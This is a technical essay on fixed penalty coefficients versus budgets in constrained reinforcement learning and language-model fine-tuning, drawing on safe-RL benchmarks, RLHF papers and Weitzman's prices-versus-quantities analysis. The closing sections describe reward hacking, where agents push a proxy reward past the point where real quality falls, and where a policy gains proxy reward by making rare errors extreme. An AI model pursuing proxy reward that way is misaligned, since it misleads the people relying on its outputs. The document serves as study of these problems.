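Above λ = 1, p always falls, so every run eventually becomes cautious. But if p is close to 1, the factor 1 − p makes the change very slow. Suppose a designer raises λ to 1.1 in two runs that differ only in how long they trained at λ = 0.9. In the shorter run p had reached 0.9, and it takes 17 time units to fall to one half. In the longer run p had reached 0.999, and the fall to one half takes about 1,270. After 500 units at the new coefficient, the average cost is about 0.02 in the shorter run and 7.99 in the longer one.

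### When training stops short

Training rarely finds the exact maximum of the penalized score, and a small shortfall in score can hide a large error in cost. In the square-root example, where the best reward at cost c is 10√c, the score at λ = 2.5 is

$$10\sqrt{c} - 2.5\,c = 10 - 2.5\,\big(\sqrt{c} - 2\big)^2$$

The maximum score is 10, at a cost of 4. An agent that stops 1% short of it, at 9.9, may have a cost of 3.24 or 4.84, about 20% below or above the cost at the maximum. The cost can vary this much because changes in reward and penalty almost cancel near the maximum, so the score barely changes.

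Paternain and colleagues allow for this in their convergence theorem. They assume that the learning algorithm gets within some fixed δ of the best Lagrangian for every multiplier, and show that δ adds to the error in the final value of the dual function. The theorem doesn't bound how far the final policy is from its budget. The assumption can also fail. In the cosine example, a run that ends at π/2 with λ above 1 falls short of the best score by λ − 1, which has no upper limit. In the bridge test, the gap vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier. The gap shrank more slowly when a single gradient step replaced that algorithm, but the agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

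Early stopping also acts as a penalty of its own. Return to the prompt with two equally likely answers, where the good one earns 1 point. Let one parameter set the probability of the good answer, as in the last example, and let the agent start at the baseline and follow the gradient of its reward minus β times the KL divergence:

| β | KL after 13 time units | After 130 | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
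| 0 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a budget of 0.33 nats, a designer who tunes on short runs will choose β = 0.1. In a run ten times as long, that coefficient gives a divergence of 0.62 nats, and the coefficient that matches the budget is 0.5. The penalty had little effect in the short run, where the divergence would have been 0.36 nats without it. The small number of updates was mostly what limited the divergence. Anything else that changes how far training gets, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the optimizer, also changes the matching coefficient.

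The stopping time can even decide the result when the multiplier adapts. Degrave and Korshunova note that plain updates on a badly shaped frontier repeatedly swing past good solutions, so a researcher can stop when the result looks best. They add that this doesn't help when nobody can choose when to stop, such as when the optimization is part of a larger reinforcement learning system.

The final multiplier from an adaptive run may also differ from the optimal value. Stooke and colleagues point out that λ may leave its optimal value even if it starts there, because each update improves the policy only partway. In the spring example, if the cost starts 10 units under the budget and λ starts at its optimal value of 1, the slack pulls λ down and the cost climbs to 10 units over the budget. The multiplier at any moment therefore depends on where the policy is in this cycle as well as on the optimal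 value. Stooke and colleagues also observe that the relative size of rewards and costs can change considerably during a run, so the value that suits the end of training may not suit the beginning.

Noisy cost estimates bias the multiplier upward. Dual ascent can't lower the multiplier below zero, so near zero it cuts off downward steps but keeps upward ones. If the true cost stays one unit under the budget, the correct multiplier is zero. But if each estimate is off by about 10 units in a random direction and the step size is 0.01, the multiplier averages about 0.44. A designer who used that average as the penalty coefficient in a new run would penalize the agent for costs that are already within budget.

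The points above concern repeat runs of the same problem. Ramirez and colleagues say that coefficients rarely transfer between problems, and that one that works for a given network or dataset may fail on another. A new network changes which policies are available, where training starts and how fast it proceeds, so any of the three failures can appear even if the task and the budget stay the same.

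## What does the relation look like in trained systems?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues made the largest measurement of the relation in trained networks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). They trained 2,480 policies on eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium.

In four of the tasks, a point-shaped robot moves around a flat surface (circling, reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing an object) and incurs a cost when it touches or enters something it should avoid. In the other four, a simulated body with joints (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) runs as fast as it can and incurs a cost when it breaks a speed limit.

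### Twenty-five coefficients on eight tasks

For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed coefficients between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They ran ten random seeds per coefficient for 35 million steps each, and averaged the return (the total reward of an episode) and the cost over the last 5% of training. The 2,000 runs directly measure how cost varies with the coefficient.

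The cost, averaged over seeds and smoothed, falls in every task as the coefficient rises. The trade-off between return and cost has a different shape in each task. In the circling task, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and hardly at all after that. In the button task, return rises with cost at a roughly constant rate. In Hopper, it rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, slowly until about 300, and then steeply again.

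Individual runs vary a lot around these averages. Another set of runs from the same paper shows how much that matters. For each task, Spoor and colleagues chose two cost limits, read off the coefficient at which the smoothed cost curve crosses each limit, and trained ten policies with that coefficient. The table shows the average cost and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | Lower limit | Coefficient | Cost reached | Higher limit | Coefficient | Cost reached |
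|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 3.9 ± 2.6 | 25 | 0.80 | 4.75 ± 3.93 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 25 | 2.31 | 25.5 ± 1.8 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 11.4 ± 2.1 | 25 | 4.33 | 14.1 ± 4.9 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 11.9 ± 2.4 | 25 | 0.73 | 28.1 ± 5.9 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 400 | 0.07 | 429 ± 199 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 3.0 ± 3.8 | 400 | 0.53 | 410 ± 319 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 400 | 0.79 | 284 ± 428 |
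| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 400 | 0.61 | 506 ± 296 |

The average cost came within 20% of the limit in seven of the 16 cases and was less than a third of the limit in five others. In the circling task, lowering the coefficient from 1.07 to 0.80 should have raised the cost from 10 to 25, but it rose only from 3.9 to 4.75. Spoor and colleagues blame the smoothing, which distorts a steep curve more than a flat one. The Hopper coefficient of 0.07 lies below the lowest value tested in the sweep.

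At the limit of 400, runs can differ widely even when their average is good. In HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of the cost is larger than the mean, although costs cannot be negative. Seven runs with no cost and three with a cost near 950 would give roughly the same mean and standard deviation. This split is a guess, because Spoor and colleagues do not publish the individual runs for this comparison, but it is the pattern to expect when training with the same coefficient produces different policies from different starting points.

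An unsuitable coefficient can also greatly reduce the return. In Ant, with a cost limit of 25, the fixed coefficient gave an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697. Plain dual ascent reached 3,387 ± 23 on the same task, at an average cost slightly above the limit.

### Were these coefficients prices?

If every run had found the best policy for its coefficient, the results would have to pass a simple test. Let λ₁ be the smaller of two coefficients, with return R₁ and cost C₁, and let λ₂ be the larger. Each policy has the better penalized score at its own coefficient, which gives

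$$\lambda_1 \;\le\; \frac{R_1 - R_2}{C_1 - C_2} \;\le\; \lambda_2$$

The return gained per unit of extra cost must therefore lie between the two coefficients, but in the table's runs it falls outside that range in all eight tasks. Return rose by 4.1 points per unit of extra cost in Walker2d, where the coefficients were 0.53 and 1.19, and by 1.06 points in the goal task, where they were 2.31 and 4.67.

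Noise accounts for some of this, but the training method is a more basic reason. Spoor and colleagues used the optional rescaling of Stooke and colleagues, which gives the cost gradient the same length as the reward gradient before the coefficient is applied. The coefficient then no longer sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. With exact gradients, only a coefficient of 1 would let the policy settle at an intermediate cost. Below 1, the policy would keep moving toward higher reward and higher cost, and above 1 it would keep moving toward lower cost.

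Measured gradients also contain noise, which adds to their lengths, so other coefficients can still produce intermediate costs. But the useful coefficients should cluster around 1, and ten of the 16 in the table lie between 0.5 and 2. Spoor and colleagues adopted the rescaling so that a coefficient would mean the same thing across tasks, and they don't discuss this side effect. Their sweep therefore tests the coefficient more as a practical tuning parameter than as the Lagrange multiplier from the theory.

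### Why the Hopper curve cannot be exact

The Hopper curve is steep, then flat, then steep again. Spoor and colleagues describe this shape as a property of the task, in which the limit is restrictive, then less restrictive, then restrictive again. Exact maximizers of R − λC could never trace such a curve, though Spoor and colleagues do not draw this inference.

With three coefficients, the inequality above applies to each neighbouring pair. The slope between the two lower-cost policies is at least the middle coefficient, and the slope between the two higher-cost policies is at most the middle coefficient. The slope therefore never increases as cost rises, so the curve is concave. This holds for any set of policies, including those of a small neural network. If the true frontier had a second steep part, exact maximizers would skip the flat stretch before it.

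Something other than the task's geometry must therefore contribute to the shape. There are three candidates:

- The runs may not have found the best policies for their coefficients.
- The smoothing may have bent the curve. (Plain averaging over seeds could not do this alone, because the average of several exact maximizers has the same penalized score as each of them.)
- The plotted quantities differ from the ones the agents were trained on. Training discounts later steps by 0.99 and rescales the cost gradient. If a step costs at most 1, a discounted total can't exceed 100, so the reported costs of several hundred must be undiscounted.

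To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat the sweep without the rescaling and plot the discounted totals of each run.

The same reasoning applies to the button task, whose frontier is nearly straight. If it were exactly straight, every cost level on it would be equally good under one coefficient, and any other coefficient would send the agent to one end. The trained agents instead spread out along the line as the coefficient changed. This is convenient for a designer, but it comes from how the agents train, so another algorithm might not reproduce it.

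Spoor and colleagues have some early evidence on that point. They repeated the circling task with soft actor-critic, using 15 coefficients and five seeds. The curve differed in shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off.

### No update rule won throughout

The remaining comparison tests the map in the other direction, from a budget to the cost that training produces. Spoor and colleagues ran plain dual ascent and a PID controller at the same 16 limits and compared both with the fixed coefficients. They counted a method as feasible if its average cost met the limit, and ranked the feasible method with the highest return as best.

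| Method | Average cost within the limit | Best feasible return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Plain dual ascent | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID controller | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining case, the goal task with a cost limit of 25, every method exceeded the limit. The fixed coefficient and dual ascent did so by only about 2%, with costs of 25.48 and 25.52, while the PID controller reached 30.84. The best method often changed between the two limits of the same task, so Spoor and colleagues advise researchers to test safe learning algorithms at several limits.

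The comparison is weak evidence about PID control in general because Spoor and colleagues used only one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that gain, the proportional term has almost no effect, adding only 0.0017 to the multiplier when the cost is 17 units over the limit. Stooke and colleagues saw damping at proportional gains of 0.25 and 1.

The integral term is also slow. In the goal task with a limit of 10, the PID controller ended at an average cost of 27.5. If the multiplier changes once per 20,000 steps, a run contains 1,750 updates, and a steady overshoot of 17 raises the multiplier by about 3 over the whole run, from 1 to about 4. The coefficient from the sweep was 4.67, so the multiplier may still have been rising when training ended. Plain dual ascent used a step size 350 times as large and averaged a cost of 9.1.

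### What happens when the multiplier has a cap?

Designers often cap the multiplier to keep training stable. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restrict it to a few values. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset, without acting in the environment. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best, picks a multiplier from a short list, and the policy takes a few gradient steps before the next pick. They report that, in tests of final performance, a list of two values was already effective and lists longer than five gave little further improvement.

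Chemingui and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that limiting the multiplier to any range from 0 to C, however small C is, leaves the solution unchanged. In the square-root example, a budget of 4 has a shadow price of 2.5. A multiplier capped at 1 stays at 1, and the agent's best choice is then a cost of 25. A cap is harmless only if it is at least as high as the shadow price, which the designer usually doesn't know.

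Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, set their cap by measurement. Their agent is a network whose weights no longer change. It adapts to an unfamiliar task by reading its own history there. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the multiplier tilts the policy away from costly ones:

$$\pi_{\lambda}(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda\, \hat{c}(a)}$$

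Dual ascent updates λ after each episode. When λ rises, the average predicted cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost, just as a variance gives the rate of change in exponential tilting by reward. This is only guaranteed for the cost of the next step and for a fixed history, and the history soon changes when the agent acts differently.

To choose the cap, Kwon and colleagues tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They set it at the largest multiplier they tried before the return fell to 75% or less of its value at λ = 0. In this sweep, larger multipliers lowered the return and usually also lowered the share of episodes that went over budget.

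The main experiments, with three seeds on five environments, test final performance. Compared with leaving λ at zero, the adaptive multiplier reduced the share of over-budget episodes in all five environments and the average cost in four. The exception was Ant:

| Ant | λ = 0 | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes over budget | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Average excess over all episodes | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Average excess when over budget | 7.4 | 12.1 |

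The multiplier increased the penalty on predicted cost, which made violations rarer but larger and raised the average actual cost. Kwon and colleagues warn that their guarantee allows this, because the network cannot predict costs beyond the next step.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and then trained language models to score well with the proxies. As a language model diverged from its baseline, its gold score rose and then fell.

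Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient. A penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

The two findings are consistent. An exact solution to the penalized problem has the best proxy score for its divergence, so a penalty should improve the proxy score at a given divergence. The theory does not imply a better gold score, because the gold model is not part of the objective. The experiment mainly tests how good the results are at each divergence, and is a weaker test of whether a given coefficient reliably produces a given divergence.

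A more recent comparison uses rewards from checked math answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoGRA*, a method for training with less memory, limit how far each update may move the policy. Before applying an update, they estimate the KL divergence q between the current and the proposed policy. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the step length, so they multiply the update by

$$\alpha = \min\big(\alpha_{\max},\; \sqrt{\delta / q}\,\big)$$

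where δ is the budget per update in nats. If the predicted divergence is four times the budget, they halve the step. No multiplier is involved.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several budgets, using two seeds each, and measured its accuracy on 500 math problems between steps 700 and 800:

| KL budget per update | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed relative update size) | 70.3% | 774 |
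| 0.0015 | 63.4% | 976 |
| 0.00015 | 71.0% | 858 |
| Falling from 0.0002 to 0.00002 | 71.5% | 832 |

A tenfold larger budget lowered the result by more than seven percentage points and did worse than no budget. This can happen because the rule also enlarges updates that are below the budget, up to the maximum α, so the budget acts as a target. Ten times the budget means steps about three times as long. The differences between the other three rows are too small to interpret with two seeds, and the experimenters say that the results don't show KL control to be necessary.

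This experiment tests only final performance. Like PPO's target, the budget limits how far each update moves the policy, not its total divergence from the baseline. After 800 updates that each use the full 0.00015 nats, the total would be about 0.12 nats per token if the updates point in unrelated directions, and far more if they all point the same way.

### Learned multipliers for language models

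A constraint can also apply to a reward model's score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied language models trained on a combination of several reward models. Each reward model has a point beyond which higher scores go along with worse evaluations, and these points shift when the reward models are correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues used these points as constraint levels and learned a multiplier for each reward model in place of a hand-set weight. They report better evaluation results, which again measure final performance.

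In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate human preferences about helpfulness and harm, then trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, using a learned multiplier to balance reward against cost. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. Ratings of finished models can't show how closely the cost would follow a change in the budget.

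Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this relation in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. They maximized helpfulness minus a KL penalty with a fixed β of 0.1, and required the average safety score to improve by at least b points over the baseline policy. Unlike β, the multiplier λ on the safety constraint is adjustable.

If the model could represent every policy, the best one would be the baseline exponentially tilted by helpfulness plus λ times safety, and the right λ could be computed from the scores of the baseline's answers. An earlier "one-shot" method computes this λ and trains the model once with it. The "multi-shot" method of Zhang and colleagues starts from the same λ, trains for one pass through the data, measures the safety of the new model's answers, adjusts λ by dual ascent and repeats. Comparing the two methods tests whether the λ that is correct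 for an ideal policy also works for a real network.

### Requested and achieved safety

Zhang and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF* as scorers. Both methods had four passes of training.

| Requested safety gain | Multi-shot: safety gain | One-shot: safety gain | Multi-shot: helpfulness gain | One-shot: helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 0.35 | 9.27 | 7.33 |
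| 4 | 3.47 | 1.88 | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 2.29 | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 | 5.23 | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 | 6.50 | 8.63 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 8.73 | 9.29 | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 | 9.57 | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The multiplier for the ideal policy gave too little safety when the requested gain was 7 points or less and too much when it was 8 or 9. Its average error was 1.5 points, which the multi-shot method of measuring and adjusting halved to about 0.7. The 95% confidence intervals for the multi-shot safety gains extend about 0.5 to 0.7 points either side, so most of that method's errors are barely distinguishable from zero.

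Zhang and colleagues say that their multi-shot method tracks all the requested levels more closely than the one-shot method, but at 9 the one-shot method was closer, with an error of 0.57 against 2.42. The multi-shot figures for requests of 3 and 4 are identical, including their confidence intervals, possibly because of a misprint. If the figures are correct, the multi-shot method missed its target at 4.

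The table also contains a sign of imperfect training. The multi-shot model for a request of 5 was both safer and more helpful than the one for a request of 3. An exact solution for 3 could score lower on both measures only if it diverged less from the baseline. At a β of 0.1, it would need about 5 nats less divergence to offset the half-point difference in helpfulness.

The same two scoring models that guided training produced all these scores, so the scores test whether the multiplier controls the measured quantity, not whether the answers are safe. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to compare the two methods' answers. It tended to pick the multi-shot answers on both criteria at most levels.

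### What the bound leaves out

The theory in the same paper relates the duality gap to how well the network can imitate arbitrary policies. Let ν be the largest error in imitating any policy, measured both in the probabilities of whole answers and in the divergence from the baseline. If scores are at most M in size, the gap is at most

$$(M + \beta + M\lambda')\,\nu$$

where λ′ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter requirement. This is the language-model counterpart of the bound by Paternain and colleagues. It has no factor for the number of steps because it treats an answer as a single choice, but the difficulty moves into ν. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities of each word can add up to 2, the largest possible value, over 200 words.

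The bound on the safety error, which is the distance between the achieved safety and its ideal value, is weaker because it shrinks only with the square root of ν. If a larger network reduces ν by a factor of 100, the bound on the gap falls by the same factor, but the bound on the safety error falls only by a factor of 10.

Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound for each method, and the one for the one-shot method is, if anything, tighter. In the experiments, the one-shot method did worse at six of the seven levels. The likely reason is that the bounds assume training finds the best network for each multiplier. A few passes of fine-tuning don't achieve that, and the multi-shot method can compensate for the shortfall because it measures the trained model. (A further theorem in the paper adds terms for the training error and the step size.)

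### Two constraints at once

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues required minimum gains in both harmlessness and humor, for 14 pairs of levels, and maximized helpfulness. The baseline was a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B model. Some of the results were:

| Requested (harmlessness, humor) | Achieved | Helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0.13, 0.04 | 1.11 |
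| 0.30, 1.20 | 0.18, 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.70, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.95, 0.55 | 1.03, 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 1.00, 1.00 | 1.08, 1.21 | −0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the constraints as generally satisfied. The average scores strictly met both levels in seven of the 14 pairs. Four of the other seven pairs missed by less than 0.04 points, which is within the measurement error. The remaining three missed by more, and all had low harmlessness levels of 0.2 or 0.3.

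The largest shortfall was 0.26 points in humor, for the pair (0.30, 1.20). Both requirements could be met together, since the model trained for (1.00, 1.00) gained 1.08 in harmlessness and 1.21 in humor. Three rounds of adjusting the multipliers for (0.30, 1.20) did not produce such a model.

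## Does it matter whether the coefficient or the budget is fixed?

Fixing the coefficient is equivalent to fixing the budget if the designer knows the frontier and it has the right shape, because each number then determines the other. The two choices can lead to very different behavior when the designer doesn't know the frontier.

Suppose the best reward at cost c in the square-root example is instead θ·10√c, where θ is unknown. The designer expects θ to be 1, so a coefficient of 2.5 and a budget of 4 look interchangeable. With the coefficient, the agent's cost is 4θ², so it rises from 4 to 16 if θ turns out to be 2. With the budget, the cost stays at 4 and its shadow price doubles to 5.

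Which outcome is better depends on how much harm the cost really does. Suppose a cost of c does either 2.5c points of harm, which is constant per unit, or 5c²/16 points, which rises slowly at first and then more steeply. In both cases, the best cost is 4 if θ is 1.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with a coefficient of 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Cost with a budget of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
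| Constant harm per unit: reward minus harm, coefficient | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Constant harm per unit: reward minus harm, budget | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Rising harm per unit: reward minus harm, coefficient | 4.7 | 15 | 0 |
| Rising harm per unit: reward minus harm, budget | 5 | 15 | 35 |

When each unit does the same harm, the coefficient equals the harm per unit, so the agent makes the right tradeoff for any θ. When each additional unit does more harm than the last, the sixteenth does about 10 points of harm, but the penalty for it is still only 2.5.

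### Prices and quantities

Economists call this the choice between prices and quantities. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) models a planner who wants a producer to supply an amount q of some good, such as clean air, at cost C(q) and with benefit B(q). If the planner knows both curves, and C is convex and B concave as usual, setting the right price and ordering the right quantity give the same result.

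Now suppose the planner is unsure of the producer's marginal cost, which the producer will discover. Weitzman approximates both curves by parabolas near the planned quantity and assumes that errors about costs and benefits are independent. The expected advantage of the price over the order is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,\big(C'' + B''\big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost. C″ is positive and measures how fast marginal cost rises. B″ is negative and measures how fast marginal benefit falls. The price is better if marginal cost changes faster than marginal benefit, and the order is better if it changes more slowly. Uncertainty about the benefits drops out, because it hurts both instruments equally. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same rule holds for several jurisdictions that regulate pollution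 strategically, if their uncertainties are independent.

Weitzman wrote about factories and pollution, so applying the formula to a learning agent is an extrapolation. In the translation, the good is avoided cost, and producing it means giving up reward. Let r be how fast the marginal reward falls as the agent's cost rises, and k how fast the marginal harm rises. If the designer misjudges the marginal reward by e, a fixed coefficient lets the cost move e/r away from the plan. That move gains σ²/r on average, and the curvature of the two curves takes some of it back:

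$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{r} - \frac{(r+k)\,\sigma^2}{2r^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2r^2}\,(r - k)$$

A cap is therefore better when marginal harm rises steeply, and a coefficient is better when marginal harm is nearly flat. In the table, r is about 0.31 at a cost of 4, while k is 0 in the table's first case and 0.625 in its second.

The formula also shows that a coefficient is dangerous when r is close to zero, because a tiny error about the reward then causes a huge change in cost. Weitzman points out that when a cost curve consists of straight pieces, the disadvantage of a price is infinite on the pieces and zero at the corners. The frontier of a finite constrained MDP has this shape, so a budget is better on the straight pieces, according to the formula, as long as marginal harm rises at all.

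Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them would be inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others. But announcing a price and waiting to see how many planes arrive would be worse, because too few would mean disaster.

Prices do better than separate production quotas when there are many producers with independent costs, because a single price leads low-cost producers to make more and high-cost producers to make less. Separate KL budgets for each prompt have the same drawback as separate quotas, since they don't let the policy shift divergence to the prompts where it raises reward most. A budget shared across prompts allows this.

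All this assumes that the planner has to keep the chosen number for a while. Weitzman says that if planners could revise their instructions continually and producers responded at once, the difference between setting a price and setting a quantity would disappear. An adaptive controller sets a price, the penalty coefficient, but keeps revising it until the cost meets the budget, so in Weitzman's terms it enforces a quantity.

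### Constraints or penalties in deep learning?

Ramirez and colleagues argue for budgets on more practical grounds. Their sparsity example comes from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), which describes a way to train image classifiers that keep only a chosen share of their connections. Earlier methods penalized the number of connections and found the coefficient by trial and error. Gallego-Posada and colleagues instead made the desired share a constraint, and report that they reliably reached it without losing accuracy on several standard image datasets.

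When Ramirez and colleagues timed sparsity training, a penalized run took 8.17 minutes and a constrained run took 8.30. At that rate, the five penalized runs in their search for a coefficient would take about 41 minutes. Using a constraint saves less time if it also takes several attempts.

In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to assign at least 70% of its predictions to one class. Only a narrow range of fixed coefficients gave satisfactory results, whereas dual ascent worked with a much wider range of step sizes. They explain that a bad coefficient makes the algorithm solve a different problem, while a bad step size makes it solve the right problem poorly. They add that with a penalty, someone has to check afterwards whether the model meets the requirement, and it becomes easier to relax the requirement quietly for a small gain in performance.

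They concede that some quantities are preferences, with no level that separates acceptable from unacceptable, and that a penalty describes those better. They also acknowledge that penalties fit into ordinary training code and often give adequate results after moderate tuning, while constrained training can be delicate and adds extra settings. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may also violate it on new data, although a penalty doesn't solve that problem either.

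A budget can also be impossible to meet. Suppose every available policy spills at least one litre and the designer sets a budget of half a litre. Every policy then exceeds the budget by at least 0.5 litres, so dual ascent with a step size of 0.1 raises the multiplier by at least 0.05 at each update. The multiplier reaches at least 50 after 1,000 updates and keeps rising, until the task reward has almost no effect on what the agent learns. This cannot happen with a fixed coefficient, because the penalty only lowers a policy's score and doesn't rule any policy out.

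Whether a budget is easier to understand than a coefficient depends on the budget's unit. Most people can say how many litres of water on the floor are too many, or how large a network fits on a phone, but few could say why a language model should be allowed 10 nats of divergence and not 20. The better argument for a KL budget is that it still holds when the reward changes.

### When the reward is a proxy

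Weitzman's formula treats an unexpectedly high marginal reward as a real gain. If the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, some of that unexpected reward will be model error. Wang and colleagues add that training changes which answers the policy gives, which in turn changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

Suppose the whole surprise e is error. A fixed coefficient still lets the agent's cost move by e/r, but the move brings no real gain. Only the loss from curvature remains:

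$$\Delta = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2r^2}\,(r + k)$$

This is negative even if marginal harm is flat, so the budget always does better. The result agrees with a footnote in which Weitzman allows errors about costs and benefits to be correlated. An error in the reward acts like a hidden harm that exactly cancels it. A coefficient can still do better if part of the surprise is real value, part is error, and the two are independent. With flat marginal harm, it does better when real value accounts for more than half of the surprise's variance.

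A KL coefficient is also in the proxy's units, so exponential tilting turns errors in the proxy into odds, as *GARDO* (2025) points out for image generators. If the proxy wrongly scores a bad image one point above a good one and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of generating the bad image rather than the good one by 7.4. The effect of a given β also depends on the proxy's scale. In the earlier bell-curve example, a β of 0.5 gave a divergence of 2 nats. If another reward model ranks all answers identically but its scores are twice as spread out, the same β gives 8 nats, while a budget of 2 nats still gives the same policy.

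However, an agent with a budget keeps using it as long as the proxy reward rises, even if its answers are getting worse, as they did in the overoptimization experiments. If quality peaks at 4 nats and the target is 10, an adaptive controller keeps lowering β until the policy reaches 10, past the peak. The multiplier measures only proxy reward per nat, so it doesn't reveal the decline in quality. A fixed coefficient has the same problem, because the agent stops where another nat adds only β points of proxy reward, which may be before or after the peak.

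Checking answers automatically removes some errors but not this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a verifier that gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1 and accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose the baseline gives a correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong but accepted one 10% of the time. Exponential tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so one accepted answer in four is wrong at every β. As β approaches zero, the probability of a correct answer approaches 75% and that of an accepted error approaches 25%. Moya and colleagues show that with a real network, the share of errors among accepted answers can even grow.

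They also prove that no method that relies only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The training record would look the same if the correct answers and the accepted errors swapped places, so a correction that reduces errors in one case reduces correct answers in the other. This result covers both KL penalties and KL budgets. A small KL budget still limits how far the error rate can rise above the baseline's, which is useful if the baseline rarely makes such errors. To do better, Moya and colleagues use audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In their experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

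Wang and colleagues object to restrictions on divergence for a different reason: keeping a policy close to its baseline also blocks useful improvements. In their benchmark, their method's score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods, though these scores came from a separate, stronger reward model rather than from people.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL budget limits how much proxy reward an agent can gain only if extreme rewards are rare enough under the baseline. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the budget sets no limit when the baseline's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

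The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of a reward above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and otherwise imitates the baseline. Those rewards are all above t, so they add at least c to the average. But as t grows, their probability goes to zero, and so does the policy's KL divergence from the baseline.

As an example, suppose a baseline reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, so that the average is 1.5. With c = 10:

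| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, baseline | Chance, new policy | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the baseline in all but one run out of 100,000. If the extreme rewards are errors, the average quality of its answers has hardly changed, yet the proxy reward is eleven times as high. A larger c raises it further, so the frontier is infinite at every budget above zero. The average of e^(r/β) under the baseline is also infinite for every β, so the penalized problem has no best policy and no coefficient matches any budget. (A real model has a finite list of possible answers, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The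 theorem is a warning about rewards that behave this way over a very wide range.)

Kwa and colleagues think that when reward errors can be enormous, capping the KL divergence, or adapting β to hit a target, could be worse than a fixed penalty. With a fixed penalty, they expect reward and divergence to grow together, which might leave room for real improvement. Under a cap, the agent can raise its proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme, and it gains more by giving up quality than by making those errors less often. They support this with an informal toy model, not a theorem. If they are right, the advantage that a budget has under small reward errors disappears in this case.

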